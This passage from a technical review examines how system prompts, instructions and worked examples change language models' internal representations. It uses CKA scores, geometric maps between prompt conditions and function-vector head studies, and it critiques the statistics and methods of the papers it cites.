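The persona and format prompts changed significantly more layers than the safety and minimal ones. The order was the same in the two largest models for which Usama and Chang compare categories. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of the layers and safety prompts changed 9.1%. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%.

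The prompt categories may not capture what determines how many layers change. The domain prompts also assign a role, such as a cardiologist or a chef, yet they changed about half as many layers as the persona prompts. The two strongest persona prompts, the Shakespearean actor (61.2%) and a Python programmer told to write only code (54.5%), also specify the form of the answer. The prompts for a grumpy old man who hates technology and a kindergarten teacher changed 47.8% and 36.2%. Usama and Chang suggest that more layers change the further the requested manner is from the model's usual one. The order of these four prompts fits that explanation, but they didn't measure this distance separately.

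There is no clear link to prompt length either. Safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and persona prompts 13.8, yet safety prompts changed far fewer layers. Usama and Chang also report a rank correlation of 0.400 between length and share of layers, with a p-value of 0.505. That p-value fits a correlation over the five category averages, not the 20 prompts. With five points, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be significant, so the direct comparison of safety and persona prompts is better evidence.

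Some of the tests also seem to use fewer than the 14 models stated in the text. Usama and Chang compared categories with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose two-sided p-value can't be below 2/2ⁿ for n models. After correction for the ten possible pairs of categories, the minimum is 0.010 with 11 models and 0.001 with 14. They report 0.010 for every significant comparison, and two of their correlations also have p-values consistent with 11 models. The differences between categories are large enough that this probably doesn't affect the conclusion, but the averages may describe a slightly different set of models.

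### How far is 0.95 from no change?

To justify the threshold, Usama and Chang estimated how much CKA varies when the prompt stays the same. They report an average of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and state that 0.95 lies about 300 standard deviations below this. It actually lies about 16 below:

$$\frac{0.997-0.95}{0.003}\approx 16$$

A gap of 300 standard deviations would need a standard deviation of about 0.00016. A gap of 16 is still far beyond ordinary noise, so the mistake doesn't undermine the finding that prompts change the hidden states. But this test only shows how repeatable the score is. The minimal prompts are a more useful baseline because they show how often a nearly empty instruction pushes a layer's score below 0.95.

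The choice of threshold strongly affects the percentages but has little effect on the ranking of the models. The shares ranged from zero to 54.5% with a threshold of 0.90, and from 10.3% to 81.8% with 0.99. The rankings under different thresholds correlated with the original ranking at more than 0.95.

A CKA of 0.95 is also a larger change than it looks. Because CKA is a cosine, it falls slowly while the angle is small. A score of 0.99 corresponds to 8 degrees and 0.95 to 18 degrees. Usama and Chang prove that when a prompt moves the hidden states by a small amount, the drop in CKA is at most proportional to the square of that amount, so halving the movement quarters the upper bound on the drop. In each of the 14 smaller models, prompts that moved the middle layer's states further also tended to change more layers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.95.

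A system prompt can detectably change a model's hidden states with little change in CKA. Usama and Chang subtracted each query's hidden state without a system prompt from its state with one, and trained a probe to identify the prompt's category from the difference. The probe was right 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% of the time at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. The same 19 prompts supplied both the training and the test examples, so the probe may have learned to recognize individual prompts instead of categories. Either way, the prompt's effect was detectable even in layers where the query's tokens kept nearly the same arrangement.

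### Does a larger change inside mean a larger change in the output?

Usama and Chang also had the models answer the queries and measured how much each model's answers differed between system prompts. They used 1 minus the average ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. Across the 17 models, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.761 with the share of changed layers. When they left out the format prompts, which alter the wording of an answer almost by definition, the correlation was 0.645, apparently over 11 models.

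This correlation across models suggests that models with more changed layers also vary their answers more, but it doesn't suggest that the prompt that changes the most layers in a given model also changes its answers the most. The 17 models also aren't independent, since six belong to the Qwen 2.5 family and all six have low shares.

In a second test, Usama and Chang had each model answer coding questions under a system prompt, but replaced its hidden states in the five layers the prompt affected most with those from the run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed how much of the answer looked like code more than the same replacement in the five least affected layers did. The layers identified with CKA therefore seem to matter for the answer. However, their position could explain part of the effect. In several model families, CKA fell most sharply near the output, where replacing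 hidden states may change the answer more regardless of the prompt.

### From movement inside each model to distance between models

Models that respond so differently to the same prompts could also become more or less similar to each other, though the geometry of CKA limits by how much. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, show that the arccosine of CKA is a true distance. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, call this distance Angular CKA and describe its space as a sphere. Each model's table of inner products, once centered and scaled to length 1, is a point on that sphere. Angular CKA is the angle between two such points, which equals the length of the shortest path between them along the surface.

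On a sphere, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let A₁ and A₂ be model A's representations under two prompts, B₁ and B₂ those of model B, and θ the arccosine of CKA. One way from A₂ to B₂ leads through A₁ and B₁, so

$$\theta(A_2,B_2)\le\theta(A_2,A_1)+\theta(A_1,B_1)+\theta(B_1,B_2)$$

The same argument with the prompts swapped limits how much the angle can shrink. Together, the two give

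$$\lvert\theta(A_2,B_2)-\theta(A_1,B_1)\rvert\le\theta(A_1,A_2)+\theta(B_1,B_2)$$

The earlier example of four reviews at the corners of a square reaches this limit exactly, because the two models move in opposite directions along one arc.

The argument depends on using the arccosine of CKA and fails for 1 minus CKA. In the same example, each model moves by 0.22 on the second scale, but the models end up 0.78 apart, more than their combined movement of 0.44.

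Unequal movement has a consequence of its own. Going from A₁ to A₂ by way of B₁ and B₂ is also a detour, and so is the matching route for model B. It follows that

$$\theta(A_1,B_1)+\theta(A_2,B_2)\ge\lvert\theta(A_1,A_2)-\theta(B_1,B_2)\rvert$$

Two models that move by very different amounts can't closely resemble each other under both prompts. Suppose a prompt moves model A by 50 degrees (a within-model CKA of 0.64) and model B by only 10 degrees (0.98). If their representations matched perfectly beforehand, they are now at least 40 degrees apart, and the CKA between them is at most 0.77. Models that move by equal amounts may still end up dissimilar, because they may have moved in different directions.

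The table applies these limits to two models that start with a cross-model CKA of 0.80 and move by the same amount. The middle column assumes the movements are unrelated, meaning at right angles to each other and to both starting points, so the new cross-model CKA is the old one multiplied by both within-model scores.

| Within-model CKA, same for both | Lowest possible cross-model CKA | With unrelated movements | Highest possible |
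|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.78 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The extremes are unlikely, since the models would have to move straight toward or away from each other in a space with very many directions. But the row for 0.95 shows that the similarity between two models could drop from 0.80 to about 0.3 even if both stay just above that threshold and so count as unchanged.

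### Why the measured scores do not fit the formula

The scores from the 17 models don't fit these formulas because they were computed from a different kind of table. A cross-model comparison usually has one row per input, such as the last token of each query. Usama and Chang instead used one row per token and computed CKA separately for each query. Their scores therefore measure whether a prompt rearranges the representations of tokens within a query, not those of different queries relative to one another.

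Token-level scores and a comparison with one row per query can give completely different results. Suppose a system prompt adds the same vector to all tokens of a query, but a different vector for each query. Centering removes the shift within each query, so every token-level score is 1. But the queries may have moved anywhere relative to each other, so a comparison with one row per query could give a very low score. If a prompt instead rearranges the representations of a query's earlier tokens and leaves the last token's unchanged, the token-level score can be low while a comparison of last tokens gives a high score.

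Short queries can also raise CKA by chance. The formula for random vectors in the discussion of the fourteen-model check gives a CKA of about 0.997 for two unrelated sets of 12 token vectors with a width of 4,096. Real hidden states vary along far fewer directions, so chance should raise their scores less, but it could still keep some above 0.95 and hide real changes. The size of this effect may differ between models.

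Usama and Chang warn that differences in chat templates and prompt lengths confound comparisons between models, though not comparisons within one model. This affects their range of 3.6% to 68.8% and their correlation of 0.761, since both compare models. Some templates have no place for a system prompt, so the instruction must go in the user's message. Others, including Qwen 2.5's, insert a default system prompt when the user gives none. With these templates, a run "without a system prompt" may contain one, in which case the measured change is the difference between two instructions.

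### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how large the effect of a prompt is. The researchers turned each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters into six "experts", one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content and one for reasoning. They did this once with system prompts, such as an instruction to act as an expert in spatial processing and focus on locations and distances, and once by fine-tuning small added matrices on text from each domain. They then tested how well each expert's hidden states predicted the brain activity of people who heard or read the same text.

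For each set, they calculated 1 minus the average CKA between pairs of experts. They used the hidden state of the final token in each short passage of a story, so the matrices compared here do have one row per input. Fine-tuning separated the experts 1.4 to 6.8 times as far as prompting did across all six combinations of three models and two sets of stories.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in angle. For small angles, 1 minus CKA grows with the square of the angle, so the fine-tuned experts were roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as far apart in degrees. On that scale, a system prompt of one or two sentences had about 40% to 85% of the effect of fine-tuning.

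This measures the distance between experts, not how far each expert moved from the original model. All six prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert, and if that opening moved all the representations in the same way, the distances between them would not show it. The researchers also compared the two methods on 45 properties. About 1.4 of these would favor the same method in all six combinations by chance. A ratio as high as 6.8 is unlikely to be due to chance, but a ratio of 1.4 on its own would be weak evidence.

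The comparison also depends on the kind of training. Sourati and colleagues fine-tuned a control set of models on text in odd styles, such as pirate English and reversed words. At every layer, these models differed more from each other than the prompted experts did. But reinforcement learning in the study by Runwal and colleagues left CKA above 0.998, a smaller change than many prompts might make.

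Larger changes were not more useful in this study. Prompted and fine-tuned experts predicted activity in the matching brain regions about equally well. Among the fine-tuned sets, those whose predictions differed more between experts tended to match the brain regions less well (correlation −0.55).

### When only one version of a model follows the wording

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to prompts. Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* with Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes video and text. They gave its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions the same film clips with 13 different instructions, such as to caption the video or to explain a character's motives. For each version, they measured how similar the hidden states were between the two instructions in each of the 78 possible pairs. They also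 used a separate text model to score how similar the instructions were in meaning and wording.

In the pretrained version, instructions with similar texts led to similar hidden states. The correlation between text similarity and hidden-state similarity was 0.78 in a late layer. In the instruction-tuned version, it was 0.14 in the same layer and no higher than 0.18 in any layer, which was not statistically significant.

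Oota and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning organizes the hidden states by task instead of by wording. Their evidence against organization by wording is stronger than their evidence for organization by task. When they clustered the instruction-tuned version's states, the agreement with task categories was at most 0.042, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The task categories scored higher only because agreement with the wording-based groups was below chance, at −0.132.

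The hidden states were also averages over the tokens each version generated. A pretrained model may repeat or continue an instruction that a tuned one would answer, and its states would then follow the wording simply because its output does. The result also comes from a single pair of checkpoints. A low correlation means only that the pattern of movement in the tuned version's states doesn't follow the text of the instructions, not that instructions move those states less.

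Even so, the two versions share an architecture and most of their training, and the same 13 instructions seem to have moved them in different patterns. When two models move in different patterns, the angle between them can change a good deal. A base model and its chat version might look similar under one instruction and much less similar under another, even if each had moved by the same amount.

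## What kind of geometric change a new instruction makes

Within-model scores such as those for the 20 system prompts measure how much a prompt changes a representation, but not what kind of change it makes. The hidden states might all move by the same amount in the same direction or spread out along one axis, and only the second affects CKA. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) identified which kinds of change account for the effect of a new instruction.

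### Turning one prompt's hidden states into another's

Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave a model the same items under two prompts. For example, prompt A asked what topic a story was about and prompt B asked what emotion it expressed. At every layer, they recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token for each item. They then looked for a single map that turns every item's A state into its B state. They tried five classes of map, each more flexible than the one before.

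| Class | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | moves all points by the same vector |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | turns or mirrors the whole cloud of points, and enlarges or shrinks it equally in all directions |
| Scaling by axis | b + (x − a)QD | stretches each axis by its own factor after the rotation |
| General linear mixing | b + (x − a)M | makes each new entry any weighted sum of the old ones |
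| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | bends the cloud |

In these formulas, x is a hidden state, a and b are fixed vectors, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D is a diagonal matrix, M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network. For the first class, the best b is the average B state minus the average A state.

A hidden state has thousands of entries and each input set had fewer than 2,000 items, so a general linear map could fit its training items almost perfectly by chance. To guard against this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map on four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every item had been in the test set once. On the test items, let RSS₀ be the sum of squared differences between the B states and the A states, and RSSₖ the sum that remains after applying the map from class k. The explained variance is

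$$R_k^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{RSS}_k}{\mathrm{RSS}_0}$$

Each class's contribution is its R² minus the R² of the class before it. The contribution is negative when the more flexible map does worse on new items.

### Six models and six kinds of prompt pair

Three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) processed 1,920 short stories, 1,440 passages in six writing styles and 1,247 short texts containing numbers. Three vision-language models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) processed 1,600 images that evoke emotions, 1,920 photographs and artistic versions of them, and 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. The prompt pairs fell into six groups, and the table shows an example of each for the stories, ordered by how much the hidden states changed.

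| Prompt A | Prompt B | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | What emotion does this text express? | largest |
| What is the capital of France? | Does this text express joy? | largest |
| What emotion does this text express? | Does this text express joy? | intermediate |
| What topic is this text about? | What emotion does this text express? | intermediate |
| Is this about a career? | Does this text express joy? | intermediate |
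| Does this text express joy? | Does this text express sadness? | smallest |

Both the subject and the form of the question had an effect. Going from a question about topic to one about emotion produced an intermediate change, and so did going from an open question about emotion to a yes-or-no question about joy. One likely reason for the latter is that a model about to write "yes" is in a different state from one about to name an emotion.

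The change grew with depth in all the models. Its squared size, divided by the squared length of the A states, was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and between 0.1 and 1 in the last layers. This means the states moved by about 1% to 10% of their length in early layers and by about 32% to 100% in the last layers.

### A large shift and a smaller rearrangement

The shift explained the most variance, dominating in early layers and remaining substantial throughout. General linear mixing contributed the second most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Scaling by axis and the nonlinear map added the least. This order was the same for all six groups of prompt pairs, although the other classes contributed more in the middle and deep layers.

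OPT-2.7B depended less on the shift in early layers than the other two language models, Llama and Qwen, did. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that OPT spreads the effect of a prompt over more directions, while Llama and Qwen may use a simpler code for instructions. But Llama and Qwen also received their chat templates, whereas OPT, a base model, received plain text with the labels "Question", "Text" and "Answer", so this experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the template.

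Under prompt B, the arrangement of hidden states in deep layers depended more on the property that B asked about. For example, when the prompt asked how many people were in a photograph, photographs with similar numbers of people had more similar states. Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling the states can't produce this change, because these operations preserve the relative distances between items.

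Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested each map by applying it to the states of new items under prompt A, then correlating the distances between the mapped states with the differences between the items' labels. Scaling each axis separately raised the correlation somewhat. General linear mixing was the first class of map to bring it close to the correlation found under prompt B, and the nonlinear map raised it a little more.

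This result can still be read as stretching. Every linear map amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation. Kornblith and colleagues use this fact to show that a score that ignores both rotations and unequal stretches must ignore all invertible linear maps. The second rotation doesn't affect distances between items, so a general linear map changes those distances only by stretching along some set of perpendicular directions. In the axis-scaling class, Cheng and Kriegeskorte kept the rotation they had fitted for the previous class and stretched along the individual entries of the hidden state, without searching for the best directions. Their result therefore shows that prompts stretch representations along directions that don't coincide with single entries. The toy example with the four reviews, in which a prompt stretches one axis, is still a fair picture of what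 CKA measures.

A weakness of the test is that it compares the mapped states with a table of labels, not with the actual distances under prompt B. A map fitted by least squares tends to leave out variation it can't predict, so its output may look more neatly sorted by label than real hidden states do.

The nonlinear map's small contribution is only a lower bound, because the network that Cheng and Kriegeskorte used can't reproduce every linear map. Its single hidden layer has 512 units, far fewer than the number of entries in a hidden state.

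### Replacing a hidden state with its mapped version

A map can fit the hidden states well without capturing what matters for the answer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore ran each model under prompt A, replaced the last prompt token's state at one layer with the mapped version, and let the model continue. For comparison, they also inserted the real state from prompt B. The result sets an upper limit for the maps, but it differs from running prompt B because all the other tokens still come from prompt A.

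Averaged over models and input sets, the shift alone steered the answers substantially toward prompt B, and each further class brought them closer. In the published examples for two vision-language models, prompt A asked whether there were people in the image, and prompt B asked how many. The table shows how often each model gave the same count as with the real B state. An answer of "no" does not count as zero.

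| Map applied to the A state | LLaVA-OneVision (7 images) | Qwen3-VL (5 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | 6 | 2 |
| Scaling by axis | 6 | 3 |
| General linear mixing | 7 | 5 |
| Nonlinear | 7 | 5 |

The layers after the replacement can still draw on the image, so the added vector may only have to switch the model from answering yes or no to counting. That would explain how adding the same vector to every state can produce a different, correct count for each image.

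The shift did worse when prompt A had nothing to do with the image. When prompt A was "What is the capital of France?" or "What is 2+2?", the shift made LLaVA-OneVision answer "two" for almost every image, including some with no people. For the France question, adding rotation and uniform scaling gave the same count as the real B state for five of the seven images.

These are only a few examples, but they show why a change that leaves CKA at 1 can still matter. A rotation preserves all distances between items but changes their components along the particular directions that later layers respond to.

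### What each score can register

*From Plato to Aristotle* describes linear CKA as a function of the distances between inputs, up to a common factor. The CKA between one model's states under two prompts is therefore 1 exactly when rotation and uniform scaling map one set of states perfectly onto the other. Only differences that remain after this mapping can lower the score.

This remainder may be a small share of the total change. In the toy example, the four reviews lie at the corners of a square. Suppose a prompt stretches the verdict axis threefold and shifts all four points by 6 along the other axis. The squared differences between the old and new points add up to 160. The best shift reduces this to 16, uniform scaling by a factor of 2 then reduces it to 8, and scaling each axis separately removes the rest. The shift therefore accounts for 90% of the change, and the two kinds of scaling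 account for 5% each. CKA is 0.78, just as it was without the shift, and the whole drop is due to the 5% that requires scaling each axis separately.

So the variance a map explains is a poor guide to its effect on CKA. With a larger shift, the last share could fall to 1% or less while CKA stayed at 0.78. It is more useful to leave the shift out of the comparison. The squared distances of the four new points from their center add up to 40, and the remaining 8 is 20% of that.

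Other scores are sensitive to other parts of the change. The table combines the five classes with the properties that Klabunde and colleagues list in their survey.

| Part of the prompt's effect | CKA, or rank correlation of Euclidean distances | Neighbor overlap by cosine, without centering | Neighbor overlap by cosine, after centering | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift for all inputs | no effect | can change | no effect | no effect |
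| Rotation with uniform scaling | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Unequal stretching, along any directions | can change | can change | can change | no effect |
| Nonlinear change | can change | can change | can change | can change |

Canonical correlation finds the weighted sums of each representation's columns that correlate most strongly. It is unaffected by more kinds of geometric change than the other measures, so it is of little use when a hidden state has more entries than there are inputs.

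A three-point example shows how a shift can change nearest neighbors. Let u = (1, 0), v = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1). The cosine similarity of u is 0.95 with v and 0.71 with w, so u's nearest neighbor is v. Adding (0, 10) to all three points raises these similarities to 0.986 and 0.99996, so the nearest neighbor becomes w. The shift doesn't change the Euclidean distances, by which w is closer to u than v is. Subtracting the average of the three points before computing the cosines makes w the nearest neighbor both before and after the shift.

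This matters in practice because several of the studies discussed so far seem, from their descriptions, to find neighbors without centering the vectors. Huh and colleagues scale each vector to length 1 before measuring distances and don't mention centering. Koepke and colleagues also search by distance among vectors of length 1, which gives the same neighbors as cosine similarity.

In their experiment with eleven models, Klabunde and colleagues computed similarity scores both with and without centering and got similar results. This suggests that the offset each model's hidden states already had under the prompts used had little effect on the scores. But they used only one format per input set, so the experiment doesn't show whether centering matters when the prompt changes.

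Scaling vectors to length 1 can make CKA sensitive to shifts. *From Plato to Aristotle* applies this scaling before computing any of its scores. In the toy example, shifting the four reviews by 6 along the film-or-book axis leaves the ordinary CKA at 1. If every point is scaled to length 1 before CKA is computed, the CKA between the original and shifted points is 0.69. Two studies could report very different effects of the same prompt on CKA only because one scales its vectors and the other doesn't.

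### Rewording the same instruction

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the maps depend on the exact wording of prompt B. They wrote three paraphrases of it, fitted maps from prompt A to each paraphrase, and measured how well these maps predicted the hidden states under the original wording. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the stories, the paraphrase maps predicted those states almost as well as maps fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision on the artistic images, they did so mainly in deeper layers.

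The deep layers therefore seem to respond more to what the instruction asks for than to its wording, at least in these two cases. But explained variance is a lenient test. If a paraphrase in the toy example caused the same shift as the original prompt but no stretch, a map fitted to the paraphrase would still explain 90% of the original prompt's effect, even though the CKA between the two wordings would be only 0.78. Testing whether paraphrases are interchangeable in a similarity study would require computing the CKA between them directly.

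### When inputs shift by different amounts

A shift leaves CKA unchanged only if it is the same for every input. In the toy example, moving the film reviews by 2 in one direction and the book reviews by 2 in the other stretches the film-or-book axis threefold and lowers CKA to 0.78.

Some evidence suggests that the shift caused by a prompt depends on the inputs. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps for Llama on the stories and applied them to the passages in different styles, the shift explained much less in the deeper layers. Maps fitted on the passages and applied to the stories worked better. In LLaVA-OneVision, too, the shift explained a smaller share when the maps came from a different set of images. A study that pools several benchmarks, like the one with fourteen models, could therefore find that a prompt changes CKA even if the prompt causes an almost pure shift within each benchmark.

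*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tries to imitate prompts by editing hidden states. Its method moves each token's state along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the state. This worked better than existing editing methods and compared well with real prompts for setting a persona. On IFEval, which tests more complex instructions, a single direction was not enough and prompting remained better. If the amount also differs between inputs at the token being compared, the edit stretches the representations along that direction, which CKA can detect.

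In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found both selective shifts and stretches at the image tokens. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B a question followed by images of colored shapes. In the middle layers, the question added a common direction only to the hidden states of the objects it referred to. Adding this direction to another object, or removing it from one the question referred to, changed a correct answer in about 60% of cases for counting questions in Qwen2.5-VL, and almost always for yes-or-no and spatial questions.

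In later layers, a prompt to focus on shape or color strengthened the part of each object's state that encodes that property. This resembles the effect of the toy prompt that stretches the verdict axis. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's states from a given layer onward, the model became less confident in the right answer. But freezing also stops all other processing of that object, so the missing strengthening may not be the only reason confidence fell.

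### From one model to two

Each of these maps connects two prompts within one model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested only zero-shot instructions, and each replacement affected a single token at a single layer. A format that acts through many tokens at once might need a more complicated map.

Still, their results narrow down what could change the CKA between two models to whether both stretch apart the same groups of inputs. In the models they tested, hidden states tended to become arranged by the property the prompt asked about. If two models do this strongly, a specific instruction should make them look more alike than a vague one would, as in the toy example where both models stretch the verdict axis. Cheng and Kriegeskorte had the data to test this for three language models on the same texts but didn't compare the models' hidden states with each other.

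## Demonstrations compared with instructions

Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared instructions only with other instructions, but a prompt can also convey a task through worked examples, or demonstrations. For example, the prompts "Map a country to its capital city. Egypt:" and "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:" should both lead a model to answer "Cairo", although they share almost no words. The model might represent the task the same way in both cases, or it might reach the same answer in different ways.

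### Finding a function vector

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* with function vectors, a method that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. The method uses attention heads, the units in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The models in this study have 24 or 32 heads per layer, and each head adds its own vector to a token's hidden state.

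With worked examples, the steps for the country-to-capital task are:

1. Give the model prompts with ten correct country-capital pairs and a new country. Keep the prompts it answers correctly, record every head's output at the last token, and average each head's output over 100 prompts. This averages out what is specific to Egypt or Peru and keeps what the prompts have in common.
2. Shuffle the capitals, so that Japan goes with Santiago and Chile with Paris. The examples no longer show a consistent task, and the model usually fails on Egypt.
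3. Run the shuffled prompts again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much this raises the probability of "Cairo", and repeat for every head.
4. Do the same for the other tasks, average each head's scores, and select the 20 heads with the highest averages.
5. Add up the average outputs of these 20 heads on the country-to-capital prompts. The sum is the function vector for that task.

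In symbols, if A is the set of selected heads and ā is the average output of head j in layer l on task t, the function vector is

$$v_t=\sum_{(l,j)\in A}\bar a^{\,t}_{lj}$$

To test the vector, the researchers add it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the model, using a prompt that doesn't reveal the task, such as "Egypt:". If the vector encodes the task, the model should answer "Cairo".

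An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with uninformative text of about the same length and probability. They used random token sequences, Wikipedia passages, and instructions for other tasks. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote the instructions, and the researchers used the five that worked best for each model and task.

The experiments covered 50 datasets and 12 Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included translating words, finding antonyms and picking the fruit from a list of animals. In the best models, adding the function vector derived from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%. The method therefore captures something that matters for the task from both demonstrations and instructions.

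### Mostly different heads

The 20 heads selected with demonstrations and the 20 selected with instructions had only 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, for both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt trigger different, partly overlapping mechanisms and do not produce a common function vector.

The overlap is small but much larger than chance. Two random sets of 20 heads would share an average of 0.6 heads in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, and 0.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. The measured overlap is more than ten times as large for both models.

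Comparing only the top 20 heads may also miss some overlap. In these models, the top demonstration heads raised the probability of the right answer 2.2 to 4.8 times as much, on average, as the top instruction heads. The effect of an instruction seems to depend on more heads, each contributing less, and some heads that contribute with both kinds of prompt could rank below 20th. However, the top instruction heads changed little between short and long instructions, so the ranking isn't just noise.

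In another experiment, the researchers selected heads with one kind of prompt but averaged their outputs over the other. Vectors built from heads selected with instructions and outputs from demonstrations usually worked better than the reverse. The heads that matter most for instructions therefore seem to also carry some information about the task when the prompt gives demonstrations, while demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

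Adding both function vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone in three of the four main models. The vectors may contain different information about the task, or a stronger intervention may simply work better. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. For some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both. This was less common when they chose the best layer for each model or tested a vector on the kind of prompt it didn't come from. Some of the benefit therefore comes from amplification, but they did not determine how much.

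Other methods also suggest that models use different parts to process instructions and demonstrations. Nam, Conklin and colleagues estimated how much each attention head in several Llama 3 models helps or hinders a task (*Causal Head Gating*, 2025). They found separable mechanisms for following instructions and for learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in 12 models and found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025).

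### Heads that describe the task in words

Davidson and colleagues note that their method may have missed a common representation. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a candidate by selecting attention heads differently. They converted each head's output into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, as the model does with its final hidden state, and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens.

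For some heads, which Yang and colleagues call lexical task heads, these tokens describe the task. After "The capital city of Japan is", one head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives "cities" and "towns". It gives the same words after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", where no word for "city" appears, so the head can't simply be copying from the prompt. On antonym tasks, other heads give "opposite" or "reverse".

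The study covered 17 simple tasks and 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, demonstrations and instructions shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly.

The shared heads also had similar effects under both kinds of prompt. Yang and colleagues scaled up the heads' average outputs and inserted them into prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from demonstrations and from instructions raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The lexical heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism.

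Some prompts may work better than others because they activate these heads more strongly. The heads' outputs were larger on average for prompts that the model answered correctly. More worked examples activated more heads and made their outputs larger. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of the active heads rose with accuracy. Inserting scaled-up outputs from successful prompts also repaired some failed prompts. This shows that the heads can push the model toward the right task, but not that weak activation caused the original failures, since a strong enough push could overcome some other problem.

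A misleading example can weaken the signal for the intended task by suggesting another one. One prompt asking which company makes a product included the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where North Korea could be either the missile's producer or its country. The model then answered "America" instead of "Dodge" for the car "Bluesmobile". With such examples, the attention heads for "company" responded less and those for "country" responded more.

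### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies select heads so differently that their overlap figures aren't comparable.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies a head | its average output restores correct answers | its output translates into words that describe the task |
| Which heads count | the 20 strongest, the same for all tasks | every head that qualifies on at least 10% of prompts, chosen separately for each task |
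| Shared by demonstrations and instructions | 20% to 35% | 73% on average |

Yang and colleagues also compared the lexical task heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both studies used, and found that the two sets were largely different. The results don't conflict, because the same model can have some heads that describe the task under either kind of prompt and others that respond mainly to one kind.

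The 73% overlap may overstate how similar the two cases are, because the threshold is lenient. A head that qualifies on 90% of instructions but only 10% of demonstrations still counts as shared. The similar effects of the inserted outputs are better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap is.

Representations of the same task can also differ by format when all the prompts contain worked examples. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, presented seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions. They also used representational similarity analysis to find attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. In each of the four models,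 at most 4 of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 function-vector heads.

In one experiment, vectors from function vector heads and from format-independent heads were added to a prompt that ended with "salty" and could call for either an antonym or a French translation. The antonym function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French questions favored French words instead, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. A hidden state can thus contain both a stable representation of the task and a signal that depends on the format.

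### Why different function vectors need not change CKA

A function vector is an average over inputs, so it is the same for Egypt as for Peru. Adding it shifts the hidden states of all countries equally, which does not change CKA. Two prompts could therefore produce very different function vectors and still leave the countries' hidden states in the same arrangement at that layer.

The difference could still affect CKA if later layers respond to the shift by rearranging the inputs relative to each other, for example by emphasizing each country's capital instead of its currency. It could also affect CKA if the input set mixes several tasks, because each task has its own function vector. Determining what worked examples do within a task requires comparing the inputs with each other.

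### What worked examples do to the arrangement of inputs

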